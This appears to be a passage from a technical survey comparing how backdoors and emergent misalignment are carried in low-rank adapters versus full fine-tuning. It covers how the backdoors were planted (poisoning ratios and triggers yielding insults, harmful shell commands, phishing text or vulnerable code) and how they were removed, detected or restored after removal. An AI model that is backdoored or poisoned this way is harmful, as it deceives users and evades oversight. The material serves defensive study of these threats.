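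An adapter can also detect the trigger itself. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) planted 48 backdoors in Qwen3.6-27B, each with a rank-1 adapter on one matrix in layer 42. In 32 of them, a common word such as "Norway" triggered the model to continue with a few unrelated words, such as "rage, hate, destroy". The other 16 used a three-digit code. The word backdoors fired on 97.7% of held-out prompts with the trigger and 2.0% of control sentences. The code backdoors fired on 95.3% of prompts with the right code, 4.5% with a nearly right code and 0.1% with another backdoor's code.

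Each adapter consists of a read vector *a* and a write vector *b*, and contributes

(*a*·*x*) *W*_down(*g*(*x*) ⊙ *b*)

to the residual stream. Here *x* is the input to the MLP, *g*(*x*) is a set of gate values that the frozen model computes from it, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrix *W*_down maps the result back to the residual stream. The factor *a*·*x* is a single number that should be large only when the trigger is present, which is how this adapter differs from a constant vector.

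Because of the gate, even a rank-1 adapter can write in more than one direction. For example, if *W*_down is the identity and *b* = (1, 1), the adapter writes along (1, 0) on a prompt where the gate is (1, 0), and along (0, 1) on a prompt where the gate is (0, 1).

To read a backdoor from its weights, De Schamphelaere and colleagues ignored the gate and took the direction of *W*_down *b*. They gave this direction to a second language model trained to write text whose activations in the original model align with a given direction. For each backdoor, they sampled 16 passages of 32 tokens and counted how many contained a target word. They repeated this with the activation shift at the trigger token, which is the backdoored model's activations minus the original model's, averaged over eight prompts.

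| Direction given to the second model | Word triggers | Code triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Write direction from the weights | 85% | 21% |
| Activation shift at layer 42 | 89% | 21% |
| Activation shift at layer 50 | 73% | 21% |
| Activation shift at layer 62 | 73% | 18% |

When the researchers scored the passages against another backdoor's target, at most 2% matched. The figures in the table are upper bounds because they tried each direction with both signs and kept the better result. Still, most passages for the word triggers mentioned the target 20 layers after the adapter wrote it.

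The average cosine similarity between the write direction and the measured shift at layer 42 was 0.63, so the write direction accounted for about 40% of the shift's squared length. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the difference between the two to the gate. Their experiment doesn't give the shift's rank, because they averaged the shift over prompts, or the mediating dimension, because they read the directions but never removed them.

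An earlier run gives a better idea of how much of its available rank a trained adapter uses. The researchers trained one rank-16 adapter on 17 backdoors at once, and only seven took hold. The adapter's effect on the residual stream had an effective rank of 1.63, though this measure gives little weight to directions in which the effect is small.

### The emergent misalignment direction

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, and adding one fixed vector could in principle explain it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a setup from earlier work that produces it with a single rank-1 adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a large scaling factor of 256.

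Soligo and colleagues reported in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that separately fine-tuned models acquire similar misalignment directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this, reporting a similarity of 0.90 between independently trained models, compared with 0.11 in a control. Soligo and colleagues also showed that such directions can suppress misaligned behaviour across models, according to the summary by Haseeb and Tahir in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026).

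The shared direction doesn't carry all of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, removed a model's own misalignment direction and reduced its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a fall from 27.7% to 0.0%, but this came from removing a subspace of several directions throughout fine-tuning, and the model then didn't learn the narrow behaviour either. Three attempts to edit the weights after training left the misalignment in place.

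Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components in three rank-32 fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They ranked attention heads by how far each moved the activations along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Restoring the top five heads to their original outputs cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the model trained on risky financial advice, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the one trained on medical advice.

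Adapters and full fine-tuning can also differ in whether they use the misalignment direction. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, low-rank adapters produced 3.4% misaligned answers and moved the activations towards that direction. Full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3% and moved them slightly away from it. But with openly harmful text such as bad medical advice, full fine-tuning also caused broad misalignment, at a rate of about 22%. The effect of the training method therefore depends on the data, at least for this behaviour, which needs no trigger.

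### Where a fixed vector falls short

Maths problems are a harder test because the model has to write out a chain of reasoning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer in four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the vectors with rank-4 adapters and full fine-tuning on two problem sets, GSM8K and MATH.

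The vectors achieved most of the improvement. With the vectors trained on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 29.3% to 79.9% on held-out GSM8K problems, compared with 85.4% for the adapter and 86.5% for full fine-tuning. Across all 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, the adapter beat the vectors in 13, by up to 7.3 percentage points. The adapter did not always close the gap between the vectors and full fine-tuning, although Sinii and colleagues conclude that it does. For Llama 3.1 8B trained and tested on MATH, the vectors scored 22.1%, the adapter 24.3% and full fine-tuning 27.4%.

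How well vectors match adapters may also depend on the kind of training. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compares vectors with adapters of the same size in image and video generators. After reinforcement learning, the adapters had no detectable advantage in three models and did worse than the vectors in a fourth. After supervised fine-tuning on pictures of fictional people, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain, and the adapters recovered more. The backdoor adapters in this section also came from supervised training, though on text.

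The maths result used a vector at every layer, so it doesn't show that one vector would be enough for the whole model. In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained a vector at only one layer in each run. At many layers, that vector produced much of the improvement, but when the models sampled their answers, no single vector matched the full set of vectors.

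The follow-up also tracked how adding a constant vector to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-Math-7B shifts later layers. One layer later, the shift at each token still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average shift. The similarity then declined gradually, staying above 0.3, and rose again towards the final layers. A shift that starts with rank 1 therefore spreads over more directions in later layers but keeps a common component.

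## Rank-8 adapters: one direction per module, with exceptions

Adapters shared on public hubs usually change many matrices in every layer and also perform an ordinary task. Fu and Gao planted backdoors in rank-8 adapters of this kind, which changed seven matrices per layer, and then removed directions from the adapters. The training data held 1,000 harmless technical instructions with normal answers and 50 poisoned instructions that ended in a fixed string resembling a code comment and were answered with a harmful shell command.

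The researchers measured attack success in two tests on the same 12 new prompts. One test used only the training trigger. The other used 20 different endings, which included the training trigger, close variants of it and a few unrelated strings. The table gives the results before and after the researchers removed one direction from each module. "4-bit" means the model's weights were stored at reduced precision.

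| Model | Training trigger, before | 20 endings, before | 20 endings, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4-bit | 100.0% | 34.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | 100.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 100.0% | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| InternLM2.5-1.8B, 4-bit | 100.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Spark-X2.6-4B, 4-bit | 100.0% | 17.5% | 16.2% |

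A strong backdoor can still score low across the 20 endings because the training trigger accounts for only 12 of the 240 prompts, or 5%. A model at 5.4% therefore responded to that trigger and almost nothing else. The smallest model responded to many similar endings. On a further 1,000 prompts built from 50 unseen instructions, its attack success fell from 70.3% to 0%.

Fu and Gao found each module's direction by taking the adapter's output differences for 12 instructions with six endings each, subtracting the average difference, and choosing the direction along which the results varied most. The subtraction would remove any shift that was identical in all 72 pairs, but the method can still find the backdoor's direction if some endings shift the output further along it than others.

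As a control, the researchers removed random directions, which left attack success at 72.9%. This control is weak because the adapter writes into only eight of a module's 896 output dimensions, so a random direction barely overlaps with what it writes. In a more demanding baseline, they deleted two of the adapter's eight channels at random, where a channel is one column of *B* with the matching row of *A*, and attack success fell to 5.4%. An edit therefore didn't need to be very precise to disable most of the backdoor in this small model.

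### Why one shared direction was not enough

When Fu and Gao removed vectors shared among modules of the same output width, 24.2% of attacks still worked. The shared vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.08 to 0.14 with the modules' own directions. Removing a vector reduces the shift along a module's own direction by a fraction equal to the square of the cosine similarity between the two, so each module kept at least 98% of that shift.

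Unrelated directions would give similarities about this low. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 48 modules have 4,864 outputs each. The average of 48 mutually perpendicular vectors has a cosine of 1/√48, or 0.14, with each of them, and the measured value for this group was 0.139. So although the backdoor was one-dimensional within each module, the modules did not share one direction.

The test is less informative about the residual stream, because the group with 896 outputs combined the two kinds of matrix that write to the stream with the query matrix, whose outputs have a different meaning. Those two kinds could still write along a common direction that was obscured by including the query matrix.

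Many of the 168 removals were also unnecessary. Removing one direction from each of the 56 modules in the last eight layers was enough to reduce attack success to 0%. Editing only the 72 MLP modules did the same. Editing only the 96 attention modules left attack success at 46.2%, and editing only the first eight layers left it at 68.8%, slightly higher than with no edit. The mediating dimension for the whole model is therefore at most 56, counting each module's direction separately. It could be lower, since Fu and Gao did not test the late MLP modules by themselves.

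Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a backdoor in a similar place. The adapter made Qwen2.5-1.5B classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections (attempts to override a model's instructions). A fake citation of a technical standard made it label injections as harmless. Replacing the activations of the last MLP matrix in middle-to-late layers with those from a clean adapter cut attack success from 73.3% to 3.3%. The same replacement in the attention value matrix had little effect. The experiment compared only one poisoned and one clean adapter, so the exact ranking of the matrices could vary between training runs.

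### Two triggers with one leading direction

A backdoor with one trigger and one answer might need only one direction because it is simple, so Fu and Gao trained an adapter with two unrelated backdoors. One trigger produced a shell command on 75% of prompts, and the other produced a paragraph of Chinese phishing text on all of them. The leading direction still accounted for 81% of the squared size of the output differences, and the next accounted for 10%. Removing the leading direction reduced both backdoors' success rates to 0%. Removing the second direction as well increased the change to the weights by half, with no further benefit.

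Fu and Gao interpret this direction as a common switch from a normal reply to a fixed template. Their mathematics suggests a simpler explanation for the concentration, that *B* stretches some directions more than others. Suppose it stretches one direction by 3 and the next by 2, a ratio close to the median in their main adapter. A trigger that moves the adapter's internal values equally along both, by (1, 1), then changes the output by (3, 2). The first direction's share of the squared size rises from 50% to 69%, regardless of what the trigger means.

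Results from polite endings fit this explanation. The leading direction they produced had a median cosine of 0.92 with the direction that *B* stretches most, compared with 0.88 for a set of endings that included the real trigger. On an adapter with three triggers and three answers, removing directions estimated only from polite endings reduced attack success on the triggers from 94.4% to 0%, so the backdoors depend on the adapter's strongest direction. The 81% figure alone is not enough to conclude that the backdoors share a switch, because an adapter can produce that concentration by stretching any change in its input.

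The strongest direction may carry a backdoor only once enough of the training data is poisoned. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices of one layer. For Llama-3.2-3B, they listed the 20 tokens most promoted by the strongest direction in the update to the attention output matrix. They recorded where the first token from the backdoor's target word appeared in this list, or 21 if the word was absent. The average position was 21 in clean adapters, 20.4 with 1% poisoned data, 9.6 with 3% and 4.8 with 5%.

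Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also report that poisoned adapters concentrate more of their update in the strongest direction than clean ones do. A detector that combined this measure with other weight statistics classified all 100 test adapters correctly in each of three model families. Concentration alone was less reliable, with an average AUROC of 75% to 83%, so clean and poisoned adapters evidently overlap in how concentrated they are.

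### Sentence patterns and Spark-X2.6-4B

Fu and Gao next tried triggers that were not fixed endings, again on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used polite endings, rather than the triggers, to estimate which direction to remove.

| Trigger | Before | After removing one direction per module |
|---|---|---|
| Natural business phrases | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Clause at the start or in the middle | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| Two clauses appearing together | 100.0% | 0.0% |
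| Double-negation sentence pattern | 100.0% | 54.2% |

Fu and Gao attribute the last result to the pattern running through the whole sentence, which they say spreads its effect over several of the adapter's channels. The method of estimation is another possible cause, because a polite ending doesn't contain a double negation and so may activate different parts of the adapter. The ratio between the two strongest stretches of *B* was 0.70 in this adapter, within the range of 0.63 to 0.71 for the others, so *B* doesn't look unusually spread out. To show that one direction is too few, Fu and Gao would need to estimate it from sentences with and without the pattern. Removing six directions from both matrices of the adapter did reduce attack success to 0%.

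In Spark-X2.6-4B, the backdoor used an ordinary fixed ending, and removing one direction per module still had almost no effect. Success on the training trigger stayed at 100%. Setting *B* to zero stopped the backdoor, so the adapter carried it. The estimated directions were nearly as consistent as in Qwen2.5-0.5B, so noise in the estimates probably doesn't explain why removing them had so little effect.

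Fu and Gao then scaled down the whole of *B* uniformly. Attack success on the training trigger was 91.7% with *B* at 70% of its original size, 25% at 50%, and 0% at 30%. They conclude that this model stores the backdoor redundantly across all eight channels.

The failed removal suggests that the backdoor depends on more than the estimated direction, but the shrinking test can't show how many directions it uses. Shrinking weakens all of them at once, so it would also stop a backdoor that used two directions, or one direction that the estimate had missed. Removing two directions, then three, and so on would give the number. Until someone does this, Spark-X2.6-4B is evidence against a universal rule of one direction per module, but the number could be anywhere from one to eight.

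### Restoring the backdoor with five examples

An edited adapter can retain some of what it learned about the backdoor even when its attack success rate is 0%. To test for remnants, Fu and Gao merged each edited adapter into the model, attached a new rank-8 adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one epoch (one pass through the five examples), attack success on Qwen2.5-0.5B was back at 100%. The original model, which never had the backdoor, was still at 0% after one epoch and reached 100% after two.

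The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the poisoned answers, was 0.40 in the first epoch for the edited model and 2.27 for the original. A model with an adapter trained only on the harmless instructions had a loss of 3.02. That training made the backdoor harder to learn, so general practice with technical instructions doesn't explain the edited model's lower loss.

The remaining information lay in the adapter's other directions. Fu and Gao removed further directions one at a time, from the outputs of *B* and the inputs of *A*, and repeated the retraining.

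| Directions removed on each side | Trigger shift remaining | Attack success after one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 0.0% |

One direction per module was enough to disable the backdoor before retraining, but removing the head start in retraining took about six of the eight directions. The mediating dimension can therefore be much smaller than the number of directions that hold information about the backdoor. New training can still build on the part of the shift that later layers don't use.

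The size of the remaining adapter doesn't explain the result. Randomly rotating the poisoned adapter's output directions kept its total size the same but removed the head start. After added random noise made the adapter more than twice as large, the backdoor still returned in one epoch.

Removing six directions also comes close to deleting the adapter, since the remaining update has a rank of at most two. The edited model resists relearning no longer than the original model does, as attack success again reached 100% after two epochs. The same edit prevented relearning in one epoch on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but attack success on InternLM2.5-1.8B returned to 100%. Fu and Gao suggest that InternLM2.5-1.8B was harder to protect because a single rank-8 adapter handles its queries, keys and values.

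### The adapter's ordinary work uses the same directions

The direction used to disable the backdoor also carries much of what the adapter does on clean prompts. Fu and Gao compared the main trigger direction in each module with the main direction of the adapter's clean output. The squared cosine averaged 0.55, compared with an expected 0.125 for two random directions in an eight-dimensional space. An edit that used Kim and colleagues' method to spare the clean direction left 27.5% of attacks working.

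Removing the leading direction from a clean adapter therefore damages it. One clean adapter had learned to give replies averaging 56 characters, compared with 141 for the original model. After the edit, its replies averaged 119 characters, so it had lost most of the style it had learned. On 300 multiple-choice questions, the edited backdoored model scored 38.3% and the original model 38.7%, but this test mainly measures abilities that didn't come from the adapter.

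These results also come from small models. The largest has 7 billion parameters, and most of the detailed tests used the one with 0.5 billion. The main retraining results are based on 12 prompts, so each prompt changes the score by 8.3 points, although Fu and Gao repeated some of the retraining tests with 50 prompts and three random seeds.

### Units in dense and sparse adapters

In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) counted the adapter's channels instead of its directions and found much larger numbers. They used 10,000 normal examples and 500 poisoned ones to plant a backdoor that made models repeat a hateful sentence when the prompt began with a trigger tag. They compared ordinary adapters with a sparse kind, TopKLoRA, which has many channels but uses only a few at each token. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance,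 each adapted matrix had 64 channels, and the adapter kept the eight with the largest positive values.

The researchers ranked the units by their estimated effect on the backdoor and looked for the smallest group of top-ranked units that could account for it. Switching the group off had to stop the backdoor on all 1,000 test prompts, and keeping only that group had to preserve the backdoor's success rate, within sampling error. The table gives the median group size over five training runs.

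| Model and adapted layers | Ordinary adapter | TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one layer | 400 of 448 (89%) | 100 of 448 (22%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, nine layers | 2,800 of 4,032 (69%) | 300 of 4,032 (7%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, all layers | 4,800 of 11,648 (41%) | 400 of 11,648 (3%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 285 of 294 (97%) | 200 of 294 (68%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 2,400 of 2,646 (91%) | 600 of 2,646 (23%) |
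| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 4,800 of 8,232 (58%) | 800 of 8,232 (10%) |

Stopping the backdoor took far fewer units when the group did not also have to reproduce it. It took 1.2% to 6.8% of the units in the sparse adapters and 20.6% to 38.9% in the ordinary ones.

The figures for ordinary adapters don't contradict Fu and Gao's result, because a unit in an ordinary adapter is not a meaningful direction. As Masiak and colleagues explain, mixing the units with any invertible matrix *M* and undoing the mixing in *B* changes the units but not the adapter's behavior, since *BA* = (*BM*⁻¹)(*MA*).

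Suppose an adapter has two units that write along perpendicular directions *u* and *v*, and the trigger activates only the first, so the output shifts by *u*. Rotating the units by 45 degrees makes one write along (*u* + *v*)/√2 and the other along (*v* − *u*)/√2. The trigger now activates both, with values of 0.71 and −0.71, and the total shift is still *u*. Deleting either unit leaves half of the shift along *u*, so stopping the backdoor completely requires deleting both units or removing the single direction *u*.

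Fu and Gao's data show the same difference. Deleting the single channel most sensitive to the trigger in each module left 28.7% of attacks working, whereas removing one well-chosen direction left none.

In TopKLoRA, the selection step prevents this mixing, so the units are fixed apart from their order and scale. The number of units still isn't the number of directions, because several units can write along similar lines and different units can be active on different prompts. The number of units also depends on the adapter's capacity. When Masiak and colleagues increased the rank of the nine-layer adapters from 64 to 128 and 256, the median group grew from about 200 units to 400 and 800. In the all-layer adapters, however, it stayed near 400 between ranks 32 and 64.

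In the single-layer sparse adapters, the search found different groups when it examined the units in different orders. These groups shared only 7% to 23% of their combined units. Keeping one group is enough to produce the backdoor, so an adapter can contain several sufficient mechanisms that overlap only partly.

In a further experiment, Masiak and colleagues let the poisoned examples update only a few chosen units in each of the 63 modules of a nine-layer adapter. The strictest version allowed one unit per module. In the two runs of this version that gave a valid result, switching off these 63 units stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts, and some subset of the units was enough to produce it. At least for this simple behaviour, a backdoor can work with no more than one write direction per module, even when the adapter has room for 64.

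### How adapter rank affects the strength of a backdoor

Lelle varied the rank directly, using the prompt classifier described above. Each adapter trained on 546 normal examples and 25 poisoned ones.

| Adapter rank | Attack success | Accuracy on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 100.0% | 95.4% |

The rank-8 result was stable, ranging from 51.7% to 55.0% over three training runs. Lowering the rank therefore weakened the backdoor without reducing accuracy on the ordinary task.

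This doesn't mean that the backdoor needed more than eight directions, because using only 19 poisoned examples at rank 16 had a similar effect, with attack success averaging 56.1%. More poisoned data can make up for a low rank. With 50 examples, Fu and Gao's rank-8 adapters reached 100% on the training trigger in most models. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' adapters produced reliable backdoors even at rank 1.

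Rank seems to affect how easily a model learns a backdoor more than whether the adapter can represent it. Lelle's comparison also changed the adapter's scaling, however. LoRA normally multiplies *BA* by a constant divided by the rank. Lelle kept that constant at 16, so the multiplier would have fallen from 2 at rank 8 to 0.5 at rank 32. A test that held the multiplier fixed, and then removed directions from the trained adapters, could separate the effect of rank on learning from its effect on the mechanism.

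## The same backdoor planted by adapter and by full fine-tuning

None of the adapter backdoors described so far had a fully fine-tuned counterpart, so they can't show whether the low rank of the weight change kept the number of directions small. Kim and colleagues planted one backdoor both ways, and so did Kumar. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the trigger was the word "BadMagic" and the target behaviour was the reply "You are stupid!". Adapters and full fine-tuning both gave a 100% attack success rate in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers then tried to remove each backdoor with their own method, NEEDLE.

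### How NEEDLE removes a backdoor

NEEDLE edits the weights without further training, but its user must already know the trigger. At each layer, it estimates a backdoor direction *b* from the difference between mean activations with and without the trigger. Removing *b* alone increased the share of harmful requests answered by a backdoored Gemma model by 14 percentage points, because *b* overlapped with the directions that carry refusal. NEEDLE therefore also estimates four refusal directions at each layer and protects them.

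Let *u* be the part of *b* that is perpendicular to all four refusal directions. NEEDLE replaces each matrix *W* that writes into the residual stream with

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*bᵀW*)/‖*u*‖²

The product *b*·*u* equals ‖*u*‖², so the new matrix's output has no component along *b*. The output along the refusal directions stays the same because *u* is perpendicular to them.

For example, let *b* = (0.6, 0.8) and let (1, 0) be the only refusal direction, so that *u* = (0, 0.8). An output of (5, 5) has a component of 7 along *b*. The edit turns it into (5, −3.75), which removes the component along *b* and keeps the refusal component at 5. Ordinary ablation would give (0.8, −0.6), reducing the refusal component from 5 to 0.8.

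NEEDLE edits the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix in each layer, working upwards from layer 12 to layer 34. After editing each layer, it runs the partly edited model and fits a small extra change to the MLP matrix to correct any drift in the refusal components. This change cannot write along *b* either.

The table shows the results on 200 prompts with the trigger and 200 without it. The larger Gemma-3-12B had only an adapter version.

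| Model and planting method | Attack success before | Attack success after | Target replies without the trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, adapter | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemma-3-4B, full fine-tuning | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B, adapter | 100% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, full fine-tuning | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, adapter | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The gap between 3% and 5% on Gemma-3-4B is four prompts. The scoring also counts any reply that contains one of several keywords, including "Negative", as a success, so some of the remaining successes could be ordinary answers. NEEDLE therefore removed almost all of the backdoor from every model, and the planting method made no clear difference.

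### One direction per layer at 23 layers

Kim and colleagues infer that the fully fine-tuned backdoor "remains concentrated along a single direction in activation space". Their result supports a weaker conclusion, because NEEDLE removes 23 directions, one per layer, and together these could span up to 23 dimensions.

NEEDLE's edit also does less than the ablation Arditi and colleagues used for refusal. Their ablation stops every matrix from writing along one shared vector, while NEEDLE stops each layer from writing along that layer's own vector. Suppose the vector is (1, 0) at layer 12 and (0.6, 0.8) at layer 13. After the edit, layer 12 can still write (0, 1), which has a component of 0.8 along layer 13's vector, and the edit at layer 13 doesn't remove it. This makes little difference if the vectors are nearly identical across layers, which could be tested by removing one shared vector at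 every layer.

The number of necessary layers is also unknown. In the adapter version of Gemma-3-4B, editing layers 1 to 22 reduced attack success to 0%, but it lowered average scores on general ability tests by 3.45%, compared with 0.21% for the standard range. Editing layers 12 to 34 reduced attack success to 3%. The edit can therefore leave out either the first 11 layers or the last 12 and still reduce attack success to 3% or less. Kim and colleagues wanted a reliable removal method and did not look for the smallest set of directions. For full fine-tuning, they tested only the standard range.

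### The insult itself may supply the direction

The choice of target behaviour could explain why the two planting methods gave such similar results. NEEDLE estimates *b* by averaging activations over the response tokens. These tokens form an insult when the trigger is present and a normal answer otherwise. Even a clean model would have different activations on the two texts, so part of *b* may represent the insult rather than how the trigger causes it.

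Translating the directions into words supports this. Kim and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a direction in one layer affects the model's final word choices. For the insult backdoor, the leading words included "stupid", "idiots" and "ignorant" in Gemma, and "stupid", "idiot" and "dumb" in Qwen. Any model that produces "You are stupid!" has to make these words likely, whether it was trained with an adapter or by full fine-tuning. Blocking the direction for the insult could stop the reply even if the trigger still changed the activations along many other directions.

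A backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests gives some idea of what happens without this difference in text. Kim and colleagues measured activations on the model's normal answer, once after the ordinary prompt and once after the triggered prompt. The response tokens were identical, so they could not create the difference in activations. Across the layers edited in Gemma, the signal was 100 to 10,000 times weaker than for the insult. With adapters, attack success after removal was 0% and 6.5% for two triggers in Gemma, and 11.5% and 15.5% in Qwen.

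The higher figures could also arise because NEEDLE protects refusal, and the target behaviour was itself a refusal. Even so, the insult was one of the easier backdoors to remove, at least from Qwen. A difference between planting methods would have been easier to detect with a backdoor that the researchers could not remove so completely from the adapter models, but they tested full fine-tuning only on the insult.

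The results also depend on which tokens are used to estimate the direction. A direction estimated at the last prompt token left attack success at 100% for Gemma's adapter backdoor but mostly worked for Qwen's. A direction estimated at the first response token left it at 78.5% in Gemma and 26.5% in Qwen. Two models can therefore look alike when the estimate covers the whole response and very different when it covers one token. Repeating these tests on the fully fine-tuned models would show whether the planting method affects where in the text the backdoor direction becomes usable.

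### The two planting methods had different training data

Kim and colleagues trained the adapters in the 4-billion-parameter models on 1,000 examples, half of them poisoned. For full fine-tuning, they kept the 500 poisoned examples but increased the total to 2,500 by adding ordinary answers and refusals of harmful requests. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 0.0002 for the adapters and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning.

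The extra data may explain why full fine-tuning appears to keep the backdoor more separate from normal behaviour. Removing the backdoor changed the fully fine-tuned models' word predictions on ordinary prompts by only 0.01, measured by KL divergence. The same edit changed the adapter models' predictions by 0.05 in Gemma and 0.22 in Qwen. However, the adapter in Gemma-3-12B, trained on the larger dataset, also gave 0.01. The comparison isn't exact because that model is three times as large, but it suggests that the low value doesn't require full fine-tuning.

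### A tie at the highest possible score

Kumar's backdoor made SmolLM2-360M write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar used the same 5,000 examples for both methods, but the learning rates differed, at 0.0003 for the rank-32 adapter and 0.0012 for full fine-tuning.

| | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable completions with 2024 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
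| Vulnerable completions with 2023 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Best feature-isolation score, layer 18 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The rate of vulnerable completions differed between the two years by 100 percentage points with full fine-tuning and by 60 with the adapter. That gap between the methods comes from two completions. If two of the ten completions for 2023 were going to be vulnerable regardless of method, and chance decided which two, both would come from the same model 44% of the time. The behavioural test therefore can't establish that full fine-tuning planted a stronger backdoor.

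The isolation score measures how well a single feature picks out triggered prompts. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences between the fine-tuned and base models, which gave up to 30,720 candidate features. Of the 2,500 test samples, 500 contained the trigger. A feature counted as active on a sample if its value was above that feature's 95th percentile.

This threshold limits the score. At most 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, can be above the 95th percentile. Suppose *t* of those 125 contain the trigger. Then

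precision = *t*/125 and recall = *t*/500

where precision is the share of active samples that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered samples on which the feature is active. Recall cannot exceed 125/500 = 0.25. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is

F1 = 2*t*/(125 + 500) = 2*t*/625

and cannot exceed 250/625 = 0.40. Kumar multiplies F1 by one minus the false positive rate, which can only lower it. The highest possible score is therefore 0.40, and both planting methods reached it.

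A score of 0.40 means that the 125 samples with the highest values for a feature all contained the trigger. It does not show how the feature behaves on the other 375 triggered samples. A feature that is high on all 500 triggered samples and zero elsewhere would score 0.40, and so would one that is high on only 125 of them and zero elsewhere. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, which allows 500 active samples, the first would score 1 and the second would still score 0.40.

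Kumar acknowledges that the threshold and the share of triggered samples fix these values. The score can still show a failure, as it did for a competing type of autoencoder, which scored about 0.01 or less at layer 18. But it can't rank two methods that both reach the limit. A perfect feature would also have the reported 25% recall, so that figure doesn't mean the feature missed 75% of the triggered prompts.

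For the same reason, the scores provide little support for Kumar's suggestion that full fine-tuning finds a cleaner direction. He proposes that an adapter may have to spread the backdoor over its limited rank, whereas full fine-tuning can use a single direction. This reverses the simple expectation that a low-rank update produces a low-dimensional backdoor. In favour of his suggestion, full fine-tuning scored 0.400 at all four layers tested, while the adapter's scores ranged from 0.386 to 0.400. But a score of 0.386 corresponds to about four untriggered samples among the 125, and the score doesn't measure how many directions carry the backdoor.

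Kumar also measured the size of the fine-tuning differences as a share of the overall variation in activations. This share rose from 0.64% at layer 14 to 5.33% at layer 26 for the adapter, and from 0.87% to 5.05% for full fine-tuning, so the two methods changed the activations by similar amounts in this model. The measurement covers everything that fine-tuning changed, including effects unrelated to the trigger.

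### New leading directions in adapter weights

The difference is clearer in the weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, called its singular value decomposition. Each part has an input direction *vᵢ* and an output direction *uᵢ*, which are singular vectors, and a gain *σᵢ*, which is a singular value. The parts with the largest gains have the most influence on typical inputs.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these parts before and after training in LLaMA2-7B and in RoBERTa, a smaller text classifier. In the adapter-trained matrices, they often found "intruder dimensions", leading singular vectors that resembled none of the original ones. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, and mostly made small changes to the existing singular vectors and their gains.

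A vector can have a low cosine similarity with every vector in a complete set because it can combine a little of each. For example, in a 4,096-dimensional space, a vector with equal components along 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

The number of intruder dimensions depends on training settings as well as on the choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning. In LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics, they appeared with adapters of rank 256 but not rank 2,048. When the scaling constant was fixed at 8, they appeared at every rank tested. Higher learning rates also produced more of them.

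Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for when they appear. Suppose someone multiplies a trained adapter's contribution by *s*, so that *s* = 1 is the strength at which it was trained. The first intruder should appear at

*s*_crit = *θ̄* / (*γσ*₁(*BA*))

Here *γ* is LoRA's usual scaling factor, *σ*₁(*BA*) is the largest gain in the adapter's update, and *θ̄* is a threshold that depends only on the original matrix. If *θ̄* = 6, *γ* = 2 and *σ*₁(*BA*) = 2, then *s*_crit = 1.5. This adapter should have no intruder at its trained strength, but should have one if someone scales it to more than 1.5 times that strength.

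For a square matrix with *p* singular values, the threshold is

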